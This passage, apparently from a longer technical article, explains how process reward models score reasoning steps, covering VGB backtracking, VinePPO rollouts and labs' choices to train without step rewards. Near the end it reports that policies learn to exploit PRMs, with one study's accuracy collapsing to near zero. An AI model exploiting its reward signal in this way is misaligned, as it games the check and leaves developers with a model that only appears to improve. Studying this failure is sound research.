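This is good evidence that a sampler's overall accuracy doesn't cap the policy that learns from it, but weaker evidence about blind spots. Failing 256 times suggests a success rate below about 1.2%, so the starting policy may still occasionally finish a method that works. The reward also included the actual outcome, so the policy could learn from a right answer even when the prover's advantages counted against the steps that led to it. Those advantages had a weight of 5 for the 2B policy, though, so a step that raises the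 policy's own chance of success by 0.5 has no net benefit if it lowers the prover's by 0.1.

### Small errors in a long search

Even small errors in a PRM can misdirect a search, because the search uses the PRM at every step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that samples each next step in proportion to the generator's probability times the verifier's value. With exact values, this produces only right answers, in the same proportions as the generator would. It can be exponentially faster than generating complete solutions and discarding the wrong ones.

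They show how this breaks down using strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*. A generator picks all three equally often, and any string without a *c* is acceptable. Suppose the verifier's values are exact except for strings ending in *a*, where they are 10% too high. The search then picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters, it produces the string of all *a*'s about 105 times as often as it should.

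Every string in this example is still acceptable, so the harm is a loss of variety. In mathematics, that could mean losing a method. If a search chooses between a routine method and an unfamiliar one ten times, and the verifier scores the unfamiliar one 20% too low each time, the search will choose the unfamiliar method all ten times only 31% as often as it should.

Their second example uses a verifier that is one step late. Its score shows whether the previous step was good but doesn't help choose the current one. A search can use this information only if it can delete a step and try again.

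Rohatgi and colleagues therefore propose VGB, which treats the partial solutions as a tree and walks around it at random. From a prefix $c$, the walk adds a step $s$ or deletes the last one, with probabilities in proportion to

$$\text{add } s:\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid c)\,\hat V(c,s),\qquad \text{delete}:\ \hat V(c)$$

where $\hat V$ is the verifier's value. Suppose the verifier gives a bad prefix 0.9 when its true value is 0.1, and correctly values the steps that follow. The walk enters the prefix nine times too readily, but once there it backs out 90% of the time. The inflated value appears in both the entry and exit probabilities, so the error cancels. In the long run, the walk reaches each complete solution in proportion to the generator's probability times the value of the finished solution, even if the values along the way are somewhat wrong.

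VGB is slow because, with exact values, its walk moves back as often as it moves forward, so a 20-step solution takes roughly 400 moves. In tests on balanced brackets and on test cases for Python programs, VGB outperformed simpler sampling methods on several measures of how closely the output matched the intended distribution.

Backtracking with VGB doesn't correct a blind spot. Its guarantees require the verifier's value to be within a limited factor of the true one. A valid step with a value of 0 falls outside any such factor, and the walk never enters it. The walk also needs reliable values for finished solutions. A developer with an answer key has them, but a PRM choosing answers to new problems has to supply its own, and errors in those values don't cancel. Because VGB targets right answers, it would also keep a flawed solution that happens to reach one.

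### Fresh rollouts during training

In reinforcement learning, a developer can avoid stale labels by generating new ones at each iteration instead of storing them. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses the current policy to run nine rollouts from every step of a training solution, then computes each step's advantage from the resulting soft labels.

Fresh rollouts replace the value network of ordinary proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a second model trained alongside the policy to predict its success. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested both methods against values from 256 rollouts. They sampled five next steps from the same prefix and checked whether each method picked the best one. For most of the training run, the value network did little better than chance, while the fresh rollouts usually identified the best step.

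The value network was well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance. It could still be poor at choosing among five steps if it mostly learned which *problems* the policy could solve. A PRM can score well on average for the same reason.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also counted how often each method's estimate came within 0.05 of the true value. The value network's rate rose to 65% during training, while the rate for fresh rollouts stayed between 70% and 90%. An estimate from nine rollouts can't come that close to a true value of 0.5, because four successes give 0.44 and five give 0.56. The rollouts' high rate must therefore come mainly from steps where the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

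Each VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as a PPO iteration for a 1.1B model and up to twice as long for a 7B one, but VinePPO needed fewer iterations. On MATH, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds of the time with the larger one. Nine rollouts worked better than three or one.

Fresh rollouts solve the mismatch between completer and policy, because the policy generates the completions itself. If the policy learns to split fractions and its success from step A rises from 10% to 60%, the next batch of rollouts reflects this, whereas a fixed PRM would keep scoring the step near 0.1. But a method that the policy never finishes still gets a value of 0, and this blind spot lasts until the policy learns to finish it.

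Rollouts also take a lot of compute for long solutions. For a solution of 200 steps and 20,000 tokens, running nine rollouts from each step would generate about 18 million tokens, assuming the rollouts average 10,000 tokens, half the length of the solution.

### Step rewards in current training

Several laboratories have trained reasoning models without step rewards. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. The company had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether a step was correct, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels didn't scale. It also warned that a policy would learn to exploit the PRM, which developers would then have to keep retraining. For mathematics, DeepSeek relied on rule-based checks of the final answer.

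Moonshot AI's 2025 paper on Kimi k1.5 also describes training without PRMs or value functions. It argues that a wrong step can be worth exploring if the model then recovers, because it learns from the trial and error. On this view, training should reward the model for repairing a step like B, and lowering the score because the step is wrong would discourage such repairs.

More recent experiments support the worry about exploitation. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained a 1.7B Qwen model in three runs, each using the scores of a different PRM and no check of the final answers. Accuracy started near 53% in all three runs and rose to 55.2% in one, but within 30 to 40 training steps it had fallen to between 0% and 2.2% in all of them. The paper's own method, which needs neither a PRM nor answer labels, reached 64.4% and stayed close to that. PRMs are safer when used alongside a check of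 the final answer, as in the experiments by Setlur and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues give further reasons to avoid step values. They argue that branching rollouts take too much compute, that there is no settled way to train a value model on long solutions, and that even an accurate value model doesn't supply a better step. They instead have the policy compare its failed solution with a reference solution, find the first error and write a replacement for that step. On the 334 hard problems, rollouts from the replacement succeeded 1.56% of the time, about 22 times as often as rollouts from the original wrong step. They fine-tuned the model on these replacements before ordinary reinforcement learning, and its final accuracy on a set of olympiad problems was nearly 14% above the original model's. Unlike rollout labels, the method needs a written solution to each training problem.

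Researchers still use rollout labels. In 2026, Li, Huang and colleagues trained PRMs on them for problems with images. Xie and colleagues also used them that year to train a PRM for selecting answers, but lacked the computing power to test it in reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues used PRM scores to train a policy, but only a small one. These experiments don't show which rewards companies use for their largest models.
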